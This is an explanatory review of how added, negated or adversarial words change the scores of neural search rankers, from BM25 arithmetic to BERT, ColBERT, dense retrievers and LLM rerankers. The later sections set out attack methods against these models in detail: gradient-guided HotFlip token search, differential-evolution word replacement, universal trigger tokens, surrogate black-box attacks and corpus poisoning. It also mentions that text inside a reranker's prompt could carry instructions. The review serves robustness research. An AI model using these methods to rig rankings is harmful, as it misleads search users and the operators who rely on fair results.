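# How Irrelevant and Adversarial Words Change Neural Search Rankings

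## How neural search scores a document

A search engine gives each candidate document a relevance score for the query and lists the documents from highest score to lowest. For decades, that score depended mostly on how often the query's words occurred in the document and how rare those words were in the whole collection. A neural ranking model is a neural network that learns to assign these scores from many examples of queries paired with good and bad answers. Khattab and Zaharia (2020) noted in *ColBERT* that Google and Bing had already adapted such models for their search engines.

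Neural ranking models can find relevant documents that share few words with the query, but adding a sentence unrelated to the query can raise or lower a document's score. The size of the change depends on the sentence, so someone who wants a page to rank higher can search for the words that raise its score most. Researchers have run controlled tests of such effects since 2020. Understanding the results requires knowing what each kind of model computes.

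### Two stages

A network that processes a query and a document together is too slow to run on millions of documents for every query, so search systems work in stages. A retriever picks a short list of candidates from the whole collection, and a slower, more accurate reranker rescores them. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) describes how the number of candidates at each stage controls the tradeoff between model complexity and the time the user waits. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) lists Facebook Search and Walmart Product Search as production systems that use this design.

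Recent systems often have more than two steps. The competition entry in *WSDM Cup 2026 Multilingual Retrieval* (2026) takes the top 2,000 documents by word matching, sorts them with a neural retriever, keeps 1,000, and has a language model rescore the first 20. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) describes a search pipeline for papers on *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba. A word-matching retriever and a neural one each retrieve articles, and the system merges the two lists by rank position. A reranker then reorders the merged list, and a last step blends the new order with the old one.

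These arrangements limit how much added words can change a document's final rank. In the competition system, a document that the neural retriever ranks 21st stays 21st, however high the language model would have scored it. In the *Dictyostelium* pipeline, the final ranking also depends on the first-stage order, so a jump in the reranker's list only partly carries over. Testing one model alone therefore doesn't show how much added words change the final results.

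### BM25, worked by hand

BM25 is the standard word-matching formula, and researchers use it as the non-neural comparison. For each query word it needs the number of times the word occurs in the document (the term frequency, tf), the document's length L, the average length in the collection, and the word's inverse document frequency (IDF), which is the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. With base-10 logarithms, an IDF of 3 belongs to a word that occurs in one document in a thousand. The contribution of one query word is

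score = IDF × (k1 + 1) × tf / (k1 × (1 − b + b × L / average L) + tf)

and the document's score is the sum over the query's words. The constant k1 controls how fast repetition stops paying off, and b controls how strongly the formula penalises length. *Okapi BM25*, a page from a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, gives k1 between 1.2 and 2 and b = 0.75 as reasonable values.

For a one-word query with an IDF of 3, k1 = 1.2, b = 0.75 and an average document length of 100 words, a 100-word document that contains the query word twice scores 3 × 2.2 × 2 / (1.2 + 2) = 4.125. Adding five other words raises the document's length to 105 and the denominator from 3.2 to 3.245, so the score falls to about 4.07, a loss of about 1.4 per cent. Praise, abuse and gibberish all have the same effect, because the added words enter the formula only through the length. In a large collection, their effect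 on the average length and the IDF is negligible. The document drops in rank only if another document's score lies between its old and new scores.

| Document | tf | Length | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 100 | 4.125 |
| Plus five unrelated words | 2 | 105 | 4.07 |
| Plus five copies of the query word | 7 | 105 | 5.60 |
| Plus 100 copies of the query word | 102 | 200 | 6.47 |

Adding copies of the query word raises the score, but in this example the score stays below 3 × 2.2 = 6.6 no matter how many copies there are.

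### Keyword stuffing

Early search engines did less to limit the effect of repeated words, and people exploited this. *Spam*, from the same textbook, gives the example of a seller who wants to appear in results for "maui golf real estate". In an engine that scored by term frequency, a page that repeated the phrase many times ranked high. Some spammers set the repetitions in the same colour as the background, so that visitors couldn't see them but the indexing software still counted them. Search engines later began to filter out heavy repetition, and spammers switched to other methods.

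In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina catalogued the methods with help from experts at a major search company. Besides repetition, they describe "dumping", in which a spammer pastes in large numbers of unrelated terms, sometimes a whole dictionary; "weaving", which scatters spam terms at random through a copied article; and "phrase stitching", which joins sentences from different sources. Dumped words were unrelated to the page, but they helped it rank only for queries that contained them. Dumping worked best for rare queries, where few honest pages competed.

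Keyword stuffing leaves a document with too many query words, which a filter can detect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey of the field, that stuffing can still affect neural models considerably but poses little real threat because it is so easy to spot. The spam detector they discuss uses term frequencies and can catch only changes that add query terms, so it would miss any non-query word that raised a document's score.

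### What the neural models compute

The usual reranker is a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and the document together and outputs one score. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) made one from BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. They joined the query and the passage into a single sequence of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer updates each vector with information from all the others, so the query affects the passage's vectors and the passage affects the query's. A small final layer converts the vector at a marker in the first position into the probability that the passage is relevant, which serves as the score. On the web-search collection MS MARCO, reranking BM25's top 1,000 passages this way raised mean reciprocal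 rank from 16.7 to 36.5 out of 100. This measure is the average, across queries, of one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten.

Text beyond the 512-token limit does not affect the score, so a sentence added to the end of a long passage may change nothing, while the same sentence added to the start pushes the passage's last words past the limit.

A dense retriever turns the query and document into separate vectors and scores them by similarity. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a BERT network to turn each passage into 768 numbers in advance. A second network turns the question into 768 numbers, and the score is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Because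 the passage vectors already exist, the system can search all 21 million quickly. They give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered in a passage about "the villain Sauron". Unlike BM25, a dense retriever can connect "bad guy" with "villain".

The dense retriever ranked a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 78.4 per cent of questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 59.1 per cent for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8 per cent to the dense retriever's 63.2. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this partly to SQuAD's annotators, who wrote their questions while looking at the passage and reused its words.

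Late interaction falls between the two designs. Khattab and Zaharia's ColBERT encodes the query and document separately, as a dense retriever does, but keeps one vector per token. It finds the most similar document token for each query token and adds up these similarities. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) points out that if similarity were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, the sum would reduce to keyword matching, so late interaction can be seen as a soft version of it. If the highest similarities for a two-token query are 0.8 and 0.6, the document scores 1.4. Adding a word to the document with a similarity of 0.7 to the second query token would raise the score to 1.5.

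Large language models can rerank too, from nothing more than a written prompt. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, sort the methods by how many documents go into one prompt:

- Pointwise methods put one document in the prompt, ask whether it is relevant, and derive the score from the probability that the model's next word is "yes". The WSDM Cup system does this for its top 20.
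- Pairwise methods show two documents at a time and ask which is better. A document's score is the number of comparisons it wins, with half a point for a tie.
- Listwise methods show many numbered documents and ask for the whole order. No document gets a score of its own, and its place can depend on its neighbours and on the order in which the prompt presents them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) prints a listwise prompt that places the full text of every passage between two statements of the task. Because the model receives the documents and the instructions in the same input, a document could contain instructions of its own.

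An LLM relevance judge is a large language model prompted to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Like a pointwise reranker, it takes a query and one passage as input, but it outputs a grade that researchers use in place of a human assessor's.

### Why it matters which words are added

BM25 treats all words outside the query as interchangeable, but neural models do not. Trabelsi, Chen and colleagues explain in *Neural ranking models for document retrieval* (2021) that BERT computes a token's vector from the words on both sides of it, so the same word has different vectors in different sentences. Adding a sentence to a document therefore also changes the vectors of the words already there.

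Dense retrievers show most clearly how irrelevant text can change a score. Suppose the query vector is (2, 1) and the passage vector is (1, 1), which gives a score of 3. Adding one sentence might shift the passage vector by (0.2, −0.1) and raise the score by 0.3, while adding a different one might shift it by (−0.2, 0.1) and lower the score by 0.3, even though both sentences may be equally irrelevant to a human reader. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but the change in score is still the dot product of the query vector with the shift, and the shift depends on the words.

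In late interaction, adding an irrelevant sentence can raise or lower a document's score. The new words can improve the best matches, but they can also weaken existing ones because ColBERT computes each vector in context. If the existing vectors stayed fixed, each best match could only stay the same or improve, so the score could never fall. In a cross-encoder or a language-model reranker, the added words affect the score through every layer, and no simple formula gives the direction of the change.

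Karpukhin and colleagues trained their encoders to give a relevant passage a higher dot product than a set of irrelevant ones. That objective does not limit how far a passage's vector can move when someone appends a sentence to it, though the resulting change in score may be small. Sensitivity to context also lets a model match "bad guy" to "villain", so nobody would want to remove it altogether. Experiments are needed to measure how much of it is unwanted, and for which words.

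### Noise, insertion and attack

Experiments test different kinds of extra words, which get into documents in different ways. Accidental noise is text that nobody chose for its effect, such as typing errors, scanning errors or leftover text from a navigation menu. An irrelevant insertion is added text with no topical link to the query, such as a line of small talk or an insult in the middle of a passage about tax law. Researchers choose this text for its content or tone, without using the model to select it, and compare the same document's score with and without it.

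An adversarial word is one an attacker chooses to move a model's score in the direction they want. It may be irrelevant to the query, or it may be a harmless-looking synonym for a word already in the document. Liu and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a quantity to maximise: K − rank(q, d + p) + λ × Sim(d, d + p). Here q is the query, d the document, p the change to it and K the length of the result list. The first part, K − rank(q, d + p), increases as the changed document moves up the list. The second increases with the document's similarity to the original text, so that a human reader notices nothing, and λ sets how much similarity counts. Some attackers write new passages and plant them in the collection, which researchers call corpus poisoning.

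The results of one of these tests do not transfer to another. A model can be robust to random insertions and still be vulnerable to an attack, because a test with random insertions estimates a typical effect, while an attack measures the most harmful change it can find among perhaps thousands of candidates.

How well such a search works depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each token's vector would alter the score and so suggests which words to try. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues describe the common workaround, in which the attacker sends the target many queries, collects the ranked lists and trains a surrogate model to imitate them. The attacker then prepares the attack on the surrogate, hoping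 it will also work on the target. Abdallah and colleagues took the rerankers they compared from public repositories, so anyone who knows that a system runs one of these unmodified can download its parameters and mount a white-box attack.

### Datasets and measures

Most of the experiments use the same few datasets. Microsoft's MS MARCO has about 8.8 million passages and a million queries from Bing's search logs. Its makers retrieved ten passages per query with Bing and had people mark the relevant ones, so on average only one passage per query is marked, and some unmarked passages are surely relevant too. The Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations, adds 43 queries from 2019 and 54 from 2020, with relevance graded from 0 to 3. BEIR combines datasets from many domains, including COVID-19 research, news and scientific claims, to test whether a model works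 on material unlike its training data. All of these datasets are old enough that a current language model could have been trained on their queries. Abdallah and colleagues therefore built another set from queries that did not exist before May 2025, and found that some rerankers handled new queries better than others.

Recall at k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the first k results. Normalised discounted cumulative gain at k (nDCG) is the sum of the first k results' relevance grades, with lower-ranked results given less weight, divided by the same sum for the best possible order. Recall suits the retriever, which should miss no relevant documents, and nDCG suits the reranker.

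The neural designs have similar nDCG scores over the top ten results. On the 2019 TREC queries, Abdallah and colleagues list 69.0 for a late-interaction model (ColBERT v2), 70.5 for a BERT cross-encoder and 74.3 for a reranker made from the language model LLaMA 2. These scores don't measure how a model responds to added words. An insertion that lifts an irrelevant passage from rank 40 to rank 12 does not change nDCG at ten, and averaging over 43 queries can hide a change that ruins the results for one. Studies of added words therefore also follow single documents and report the change in score or rank, or an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing that goal, which differs from study to study.

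## First controlled tests of unrelated text and negation (from 2020)

Researchers test whether a property of a text affects its relevance score by comparing two documents that differ only, or mainly, in that property. If two passages are identical except for an extra sentence at the end of one, that sentence must account for any difference in score. *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) used such pairs in the first large-scale study of what neural ranking models respond to.

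### Scoring a pair of documents

MacAvaney and colleagues obtained their pairs in three ways:

- Measure-and-match tests pair existing documents that are equal in one measured property and differ in another. Two passages might have the same length, for example, while one contains the query's words more often.
- Textual manipulation tests edit a document automatically, for instance by putting its words in random order, and pair the edited version with the original.
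- Dataset transfer tests borrow pairs that people wrote for another purpose, such as sentences from English tests and the versions that fluent speakers corrected.

Matched documents can still differ in ways nobody measured. Automatic editing isolates the change but can produce text nobody would publish. Borrowed pairs contain text that people wrote, but the researchers often had to make up a query for it.

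A pair counts as +1 if the first document's score is higher by more than a threshold δ, −1 if it is lower by more than δ, and 0 otherwise. The result of a test is the average over all pairs:

s = (number of +1 pairs − number of −1 pairs) / number of pairs

In the manipulation tests, the edited document comes first, so a positive s means the edit raised scores more often than it lowered them, and a negative s means the opposite. If an edit raised the scores of 60 per cent of passages, lowered those of 17 per cent and changed the rest by no more than δ, s would be +0.43.

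The threshold δ excludes score changes too small to affect a ranking. Because each model's scores have their own scale, MacAvaney and colleagues set δ separately for each model, using the median gap between neighbouring scores in the top ten results for many queries. A change larger than δ would be enough to swap two neighbours in the top ten about half the time.

The average shows the direction of an effect but not its size, since a jump to first place counts the same as a swap with the next document. It can also hide effects that cancel out. One test replaced relevant passages with the query itself. With EPIC, a BERT-based model that encodes the query and the document separately, the score rose for 1,321 passages and fell for 1,129, so the average was only +0.08.

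### Removing, shuffling and adding text

The manipulation tests used the 43 TREC queries from 2019 and about 9,260 query-passage pairs. The models included EPIC, a BERT cross-encoder, and a reranker made from T5, another pretrained language model. All three had learned to rank from MS MARCO.

| Change to the passage | BM25 | BERT | T5 | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stop words and punctuation | 0.00 | +0.18 | −0.83 | −0.94 |
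| Shuffle all the words | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.72 | −0.82 |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Append a non-relevant sentence | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| The same, relevant passages only | −0.18 | +0.13 | +0.27 | +0.34 |

Stop words are very common words, such as "the" and "of", that many search engines discard. Removing them and the punctuation lowered most scores from T5 and EPIC. With BERT, the effect depended on the passage's relevance. It was +0.34 for passages that were at best on the right topic and −0.26 for relevant ones. EPIC uses the same pretrained network as the BERT cross-encoder, so the network alone doesn't determine how a ranker responds to an edit.

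Shuffling the words lowered scores in all three neural models, and more so for relevant passages (−0.66 for BERT, −0.85 for T5 and −0.90 for EPIC). Most people would want this, since a shuffled passage no longer answers anything. Reordering whole sentences had a much smaller effect.

Appending a non-relevant sentence to a passage tended to raise its score from all three neural models, even when the passage was already relevant. Length doesn't explain the increase, because when MacAvaney and colleagues compared passages of equal relevance but different length, the values for the three models lay between −0.01 and +0.06. Useful additions could lower scores. Appending search terms that another model had generated for the passage gave values of −0.22 for BERT and −0.47 for T5, compared with +0.33 for BM25. MacAvaney and colleagues warned that publishers might raise their rankings by adding non-relevant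 text.

However, many of the "non-relevant" sentences probably came from passages that share the query's subject or vocabulary. TREC's assessors had graded these passages 0, but assessors grade passages that some search system has already retrieved for the query. The BM25 results also suggest an overlap. When the sentences were added to passages that were not relevant themselves, BM25 had a value of +0.06, so some of the sentences must have contained query words. The test therefore shows that sentences that don't answer the query can raise a score, but it doesn't show that sentences on entirely different subjects can. Researchers began testing sentences of that kind, including hateful ones, in 2024.

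Style also affected scores. When two versions of a sentence differed only in fluency, the corrected one tended to score higher (+0.10 for BERT, +0.12 for T5 and +0.19 for EPIC). More formal wording gave +0.10 with T5 and EPIC but −0.05 with BERT. These effects are weaker than those of shuffling, but the edits were also much smaller.

### Five tests of robustness

An extra sentence is only one of the things that can upset a ranking. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, divided robustness into three kinds, two of which they split again to make five tasks:

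- Performance variance is how unevenly a model performs across queries like those in its training data.
- Generalisation is how well it performs on new types of query, or on a new collection.
- Defensive ability is how well it withstands edits to the query, or edits to the documents.

The tests compared BM25 and a similar word-counting formula with three learning-to-rank models and six neural models. The learning-to-rank models combine hand-designed features such as BM25 scores. Of the neural models, only BERT and ColBERT were pretrained.

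BERT and ColBERT did best on variance. ColBERT left 38 per cent of MS MARCO queries without a relevant document in the top ten, compared with 43 per cent for BERT and 56 per cent for BM25. The order reversed when the systems were trained on one collection and tested on another. BERT's mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO was 0.280 when it was trained on MS MARCO, but 0.109 when it was trained on a collection of government web pages. BM25, which has only two constants to tune, fell only from 0.278 to 0.273.

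For the query edits, Wu and colleagues added, removed or replaced one random word. ColBERT's score fell from 0.336 to 0.222, BERT's from 0.280 to 0.193 and BM25's from 0.261 to 0.192. The learning-to-rank model LambdaMART fell only from 0.271 to 0.248, so it then scored higher than all three. DSSM, an older neural model, lost just 1 per cent, but it started at only 0.122. These figures don't isolate the effect of an extra word, because they combine all three kinds of edit and removing a word can make a query lose its meaning.

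The document edits came from a contest in which students rewrote pages over eight rounds and earned bonus marks for ranking high. The students didn't know how the ranking function worked, so the edits reflect ordinary efforts to rank higher, not attacks fitted to each model. The two word-counting formulas changed their top result least often. Assessors judged 1,113 of the 1,279 documents relevant, and a change at the top often replaced one good page with another.

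Wu and colleagues concluded that neural models were less robust than the alternatives in most cases, though some ranked first on two of the five tasks. BERT and ColBERT had the steadiest results on ordinary queries, but they were among the models whose performance fell the most when one query word changed.

### When a negation doesn't change the ranking

In the *ABNIRML* tests, some text raised scores that it should have lowered or left unchanged. The opposite failure occurs when a word reverses a document's meaning and the ranking stays the same. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) gives an example from Google Search. For a query about what to do after a seizure, Google displayed actions that a hospital's web page had listed as things *not* to do, including holding the person down and putting something in their mouth.

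Their benchmark has 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that differ in a negation and little else. In one pair, the first paragraph says that steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that it did so throughout the Americas. For each paragraph, paid workers wrote a query that only that paragraph in the pair answers. In this example, the queries were about which countries did not replace nickel and which did. The workers could not use words that appeared in only one of the two paragraphs, so matching words barely helps.

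A model passes a pair only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both queries. Random guessing is right half the time on each query, so it passes a quarter of the pairs. A model that always ranks the same paragraph first for both queries gets one right and one wrong, so it passes none. A paired accuracy below 25 per cent therefore means that switching to the opposite query usually leaves the order unchanged.

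Every dense retriever in the original study scored below 12 per cent. The two ColBERT versions scored 13.0 and 19.7 per cent. The cross-encoders ranged from 22.4 per cent to 50.6 per cent, the score of the largest T5 reranker, which has 2.85 billion parameters. Three people each tried ten pairs and got them all right. This was a small check, but enough to show that the task isn't hard for a human reader.

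Weller and colleagues found that dense retrievers gave the two paragraphs nearly identical vectors. They also inspected a sample of ColBERT's token matches and found that a negation word was never the best match for any query token, so it contributed nothing directly to the score. A model can also have low accuracy when the negation does change its scores. When cross-encoders failed a pair, they usually ranked the paragraph with the negation first for both queries, so the negation moved the score in the same direction whether or not the query called for it, much as an irrelevant insertion might.

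The weakness comes partly from training data, because MS MARCO contains little negation. After further training on *NevIR* examples, a dense retriever and ColBERT scored about 50 per cent and a T5 cross-encoder about 75 per cent, but ordinary search results got worse.

### Language models as rerankers

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the experiments and got nearly the same scores. They also added newer models, including listwise language-model rerankers.

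| Type of model | Models tested in 2023 (% of pairs) | Models added in 2025 (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retrievers | 6.8–11.1 | 6.8–39.0 |
| Late interaction | 13.0–19.7 | none |
| Cross-encoders | 22.4–50.6 | 31.6–65.2 |
| Prompted language models | none | 11.4–77.3 |

OpenAI's o3-mini, which generates reasoning before its answer, scored 77.3 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 70.1. Small language models did far worse: one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 11.4 per cent, and one with 3 billion scored 25.7, about the same as guessing. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 76.9 per cent but lowered Mistral-7B's from 46.3 to 39.0. Larger models did not always score higher. A cross-encoder from the company Jina, with only 278 million parameters, scored 65.2 per cent, while one with 7 billion scored 31.6. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that Jina used more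 or better training data on negation, but the company has not published the data.

They also reduced the harm that extra training did to ranking on MS MARCO. When they kept the version of a T5 cross-encoder that did best on negation, it passed 71.3 per cent of pairs, but its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO was only 0.16. The version with the best average of the two measures passed 71.6 per cent of pairs and had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.30, so much of the harm came from training for too long.

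These tests gave the model only two paragraphs to compare, whereas a working reranker has to pick out the right one from many. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, tested the *NevIR* pairs inside full lists of retrieved passages. Merging the scores of three retrievers passed 10.8 per cent of pairs. Rescoring the first 20 passages with a BGE cross-encoder raised this to 43.4 per cent, and Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open language model, raised it to 59.0 per cent.

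Qwen graded each paragraph separately on a scale from 0 to 4. It gave the two paragraphs the same grade for 27 per cent of queries, and these ties accounted for 61 per cent of the remaining errors. In most of the ties, both paragraphs received a 4, the grade for a paragraph that explicitly meets every condition in the query. Pairwise and listwise prompts avoid this problem.

Bian and colleagues also show that a pair test can mislead, because a ranker can improve on it while placing the right paragraph much lower overall. They trained a ranker only on pairs that differed by a negation. It put the right paragraph above the other one in its pair for 56.6 per cent of queries, up from 52.3 per cent for the merged scores, but the right paragraph's average position fell from about 4th to about 92nd.

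Other recent results suggest that the weakness persists. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent language models gave the same answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases after a negation was added to the question, for example by giving "Madrid" as a city that is not the capital of Spain. These rates are for question answering, not ranking, so they don't apply directly to rerankers.

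*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested retrievers by adding documents with negated statements to six collections and measuring how many distinct points the first 20 results covered. On a score from 0 to 1 that also penalises repetition, the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost 0.27 on one collection and BM25 lost 0.13. The negated statements also counted as new points to cover, so part of the loss may come from having more points to fit into the same 20 results.

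### Queries that exclude something

A negation can also appear in the query, as when someone wants science-fiction films from 2019 other than *Avengers: Endgame*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ExcluIR*, built 3,452 such queries, each with a document the user wants and one the query rules out. ChatGPT drafted the queries, and 17 workers checked or rewrote them. They measured how often the wanted document ranks above the excluded one, so guessing scores 50 per cent here, not 25.

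BM25 scored 53.5 per cent. The neural models that Zhang and colleagues trained on Natural Questions scored between 57 and 68 per cent, and those they trained on another question set, HotpotQA, scored between 51 and 57 per cent.

ColBERT's scoring rule makes exclusion especially difficult because the excluded name matches strongly in the document that the user doesn't want. In one example, the name of an excluded band matched strongly, while the word "excluding" matched nothing well. Adding some 70,000 exclusionary queries to the training data left ColBERT at about 60 per cent but raised SEAL, a model that finds documents by generating phrases from them, from 60 to 78 per cent.

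Learning to handle negation in documents doesn't necessarily help a model handle exclusion in queries. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained models on one benchmark and tested them on the other, only the T5 cross-encoder improved regardless of which benchmark it was trained on. ColBERT, Mistral-7B and the dense retriever improved only on the kind of negation in their training data.

*E-SENS* (2026) offers a way to handle exclusions in queries without retraining. It separates the excluded part of the query from the rest and lowers the scores of documents that match the excluded part. The method doesn't change the document vectors, so it also works when a search system has computed them in advance or gets them from a closed commercial service.

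## Attacks that add or replace a few words (from 2020)

MacAvaney and colleagues chose their edits in advance and applied the same ones to every passage. An attacker can instead try thousands of edits on one document and keep whichever changes its score the most. Raval and Verma (2020), in *One word at a time*, did this to three neural ranking models, DRMM, Duet and KNRM. All three are older than the BERT rerankers, and in this study they used fixed word vectors, which don't change with the surrounding text.

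### Replacing words by trial and error

Raval and Verma took relevant documents from the top five results and tried to push them down by replacing one, three or five words. The attack was black-box and used only the score of each edited document. Their search method, differential evolution, starts with 500 random candidate edits. Each candidate lists the positions to change and the size of each change. The method makes a new candidate by taking one old candidate, b, and adding a multiple of the difference between two others, c and d:

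new candidate = b + F × (c − d)

It keeps the candidates that give the document the lowest scores and repeats the process for 100 rounds. As a baseline, Raval and Verma also replaced a random word with the word that had the most similar vector. The table gives the share of MS MARCO documents that fell when one word changed.

| Model | Fell at least 1 place, random word | Fell at least 1 place, attack | Fell at least 5 places, random word | Fell at least 5 places, attack |
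|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMM | 67% | 100% | 0% | 11% |
| Duet | 50% | 100% | 0% | 87% |
| KNRM | 58% | 100% | 1% | 89% |

The attack lowered every document by at least one place, but a random replacement did the same to at least half of them. A fall of five places is better evidence of an attack, because random replacements almost never caused a fall that large. Each list had only 50 documents. Replacing one word pushed a relevant document below an average of 11.5 non-relevant ones with KNRM and 0.9 with DRMM.

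Some of the falls were reasonable. With DRMM, the attack changed a query word in 65 per cent of the MS MARCO documents, and a document that loses a query word may be a worse answer. Raval and Verma therefore ran a version that penalised changes to query words. Falls of at least five places remained about as common (15 per cent for DRMM, 81 for Duet and 89 for KNRM), so the attack didn't depend on removing those words. A stricter version penalised any replacement whose vector was far from the original word's. The rates were then 0.3 per cent for DRMM, 3 for Duet and 45 for KNRM, so only KNRM was still easy to attack with closely related words.

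Adding a query word could also lower a passage's score. For the query "what can be powered by wind", replacing one word of a passage about wind power with "wind" moved the passage down 12 places in DRMM's ranking. Under BM25, an extra copy of a query word normally raises the score.

### Estimating the effect of every word at once

With these settings, differential evolution runs the model about 50,000 times per document. A white-box attacker can search much faster with HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues introduced in 2017 to fool text classifiers. In one of their examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news report about Soweto switched a classifier's label from world news to science and technology.

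Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, adapted HotFlip to a BERT cross-encoder. To demote a document, the attacker looks for the tokens x that solve

minimise over x: Φ(q, d ⊙ x)

Here Φ is the relevance score, q is the query and d is the document. The symbol ⊙ means inserting the tokens at a chosen position in the document or replacing existing tokens with them. Wang and colleagues allowed at most 20 tokens. To promote a document, the attacker maximises the same score.

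BERT's vocabulary has about 30,500 tokens, so there are about 2.6 × 10²² ways to fill five positions. Even testing every token at each position separately would take about 150,000 runs of the model. HotFlip needs one forward pass, which computes the score, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The gradient at a position has one number for each entry of the token's vector, and that number is the rate at which the score changes as the entry increases. If xᵢ is the vector of the token now at position i and v is the vector of a candidate, the estimated change in score is the dot product

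(v − xᵢ) · ∇Φ

where ∇Φ is the gradient at that position. This is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the score as if it changed along a straight line.

Suppose vectors have two entries, the position to fill holds a placeholder token with the vector (0, 0), and the gradient there is (0.5, −1.0).

| Candidate vector | Calculation | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1.0) | 0 |
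| (−0.2, −0.6) | −0.2 × 0.5 + (−0.6) × (−1.0) | +0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1.0) | −0.2 |

An attacker picks (−0.2, −0.6) to promote the document or (0.6, 0.5) to demote it. The estimate for (0.4, 0.2) is zero because the two terms of its dot product cancel out. Computing these dot products for the whole vocabulary takes little computation compared with running the model.

The true change can differ from the estimate because a real word's vector may be far from the placeholder's, and the score doesn't change linearly over that distance. The attacker therefore uses the estimates to shortlist words, then runs the model on those words to get their true scores.

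When an attack fills several positions, the best word for the first position may not belong to the best combination. Beam search therefore keeps several partial answers. With a beam of two, it keeps the two best words for the first position, tries the shortlisted words for the second position with each of them, and keeps the two best pairs. Wang and colleagues repeated this procedure until the score stopped falling.

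They also searched for one set of tokens that would work for every query. The idea comes from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. For rankings, the objective becomes the average score over all the pairs of query and document in the dataset D:

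minimise over x: E₍q,d₎∼D [Φ(q, d ⊙ x)]

The search is the same, except that it uses the average over all the pairs, so it can select a token that greatly lowers most scores even if it raises a few. An attacker can reuse such tokens without knowing what a user will search for.

### Measuring the strength of an attack

In a list of 100, a document in first place can fall 99 places, but one at rank 75 can fall only 25. Wang and colleagues therefore use a normalised rank shift, which is the number of places a document moves divided by the largest number it could have moved. A document that falls from rank 10 to rank 93 has a shift of 83/90, or 0.92. Their printed formula divides by the number of places below the document, which works only for falls. For a rise, the largest possible move is to first place, so a document that climbs from rank 80 to rank 20 has a shift of 60/79, or 0.76.

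*Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023) uses almost the same name for a different measure. This measure is the document's rise in rank divided by its original rank, or 0 if the document doesn't enter the retriever's candidate list. If that list has 1,000 places, a document that climbs from rank 5,000 to rank 500 has a shift of 90 per cent, although few users would see it there.

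*PRADA* (2022) describes an attack that replaces important words with synonyms. Its success rate is the percentage of attacked documents that rise at least one place in the ranking. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists two measures of how far documents move: the average number of places gained and the percentage of documents that enter the top K results.

All of these figures should be compared with a random baseline. Wang and Yu (2025), in *DeRAG*, used differential evolution to add up to five tokens to the query so that a chosen wrong document would rank highly. With a dense retriever on MS MARCO, one version of the attack put that document in the top ten for every query and another did so for 97 per cent, but five random tokens did so for 76 per cent. The gap was larger on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where the rates were 57 and 47 per cent for the attack and 12 per cent for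 random tokens. Wang and Yu searched only 1,000 documents per dataset, which makes the top ten easier to reach than in a full collection.

Two other measures describe how much an attack alters the text. The perturbation percentage is the share of a document's words that the attack changes, so changing three words out of 60 gives 5 per cent. Semantic similarity is the similarity between the vectors of the original and edited texts. *PRADA* computes these vectors with a neural network called the Universal Sentence Encoder.

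A high similarity doesn't prove that the meaning stayed the same. Replacing one word in a hundred may hardly change a document's vector, even if the new word is "not". The *NevIR* tests found this weakness in dense retrievers. Similarity also doesn't show whether the new text is readable. Wang and colleagues accepted that their added tokens would look less natural than synonyms, because they also wanted to learn which words the model responds to.

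### How many words, and where

Wang and colleagues attacked lists of 100 documents. They trained one BERT ranker on MS MARCO passages and another on ClueWeb09, a collection of web pages. For each query, they demoted ten documents from the top half and promoted ten from the bottom half. They labelled the top half relevant and the bottom half non-relevant, so the labels come from the ranking, not from human assessors. The table gives the average normalised rank shift when the tokens are at the start of the document.

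| Documents | Direction | Tokens chosen for each query | Same tokens for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 3 tokens | Demotion | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| MS MARCO, 3 tokens | Promotion | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| ClueWeb09, 5 tokens | Demotion | 0.86 | 0.84 |
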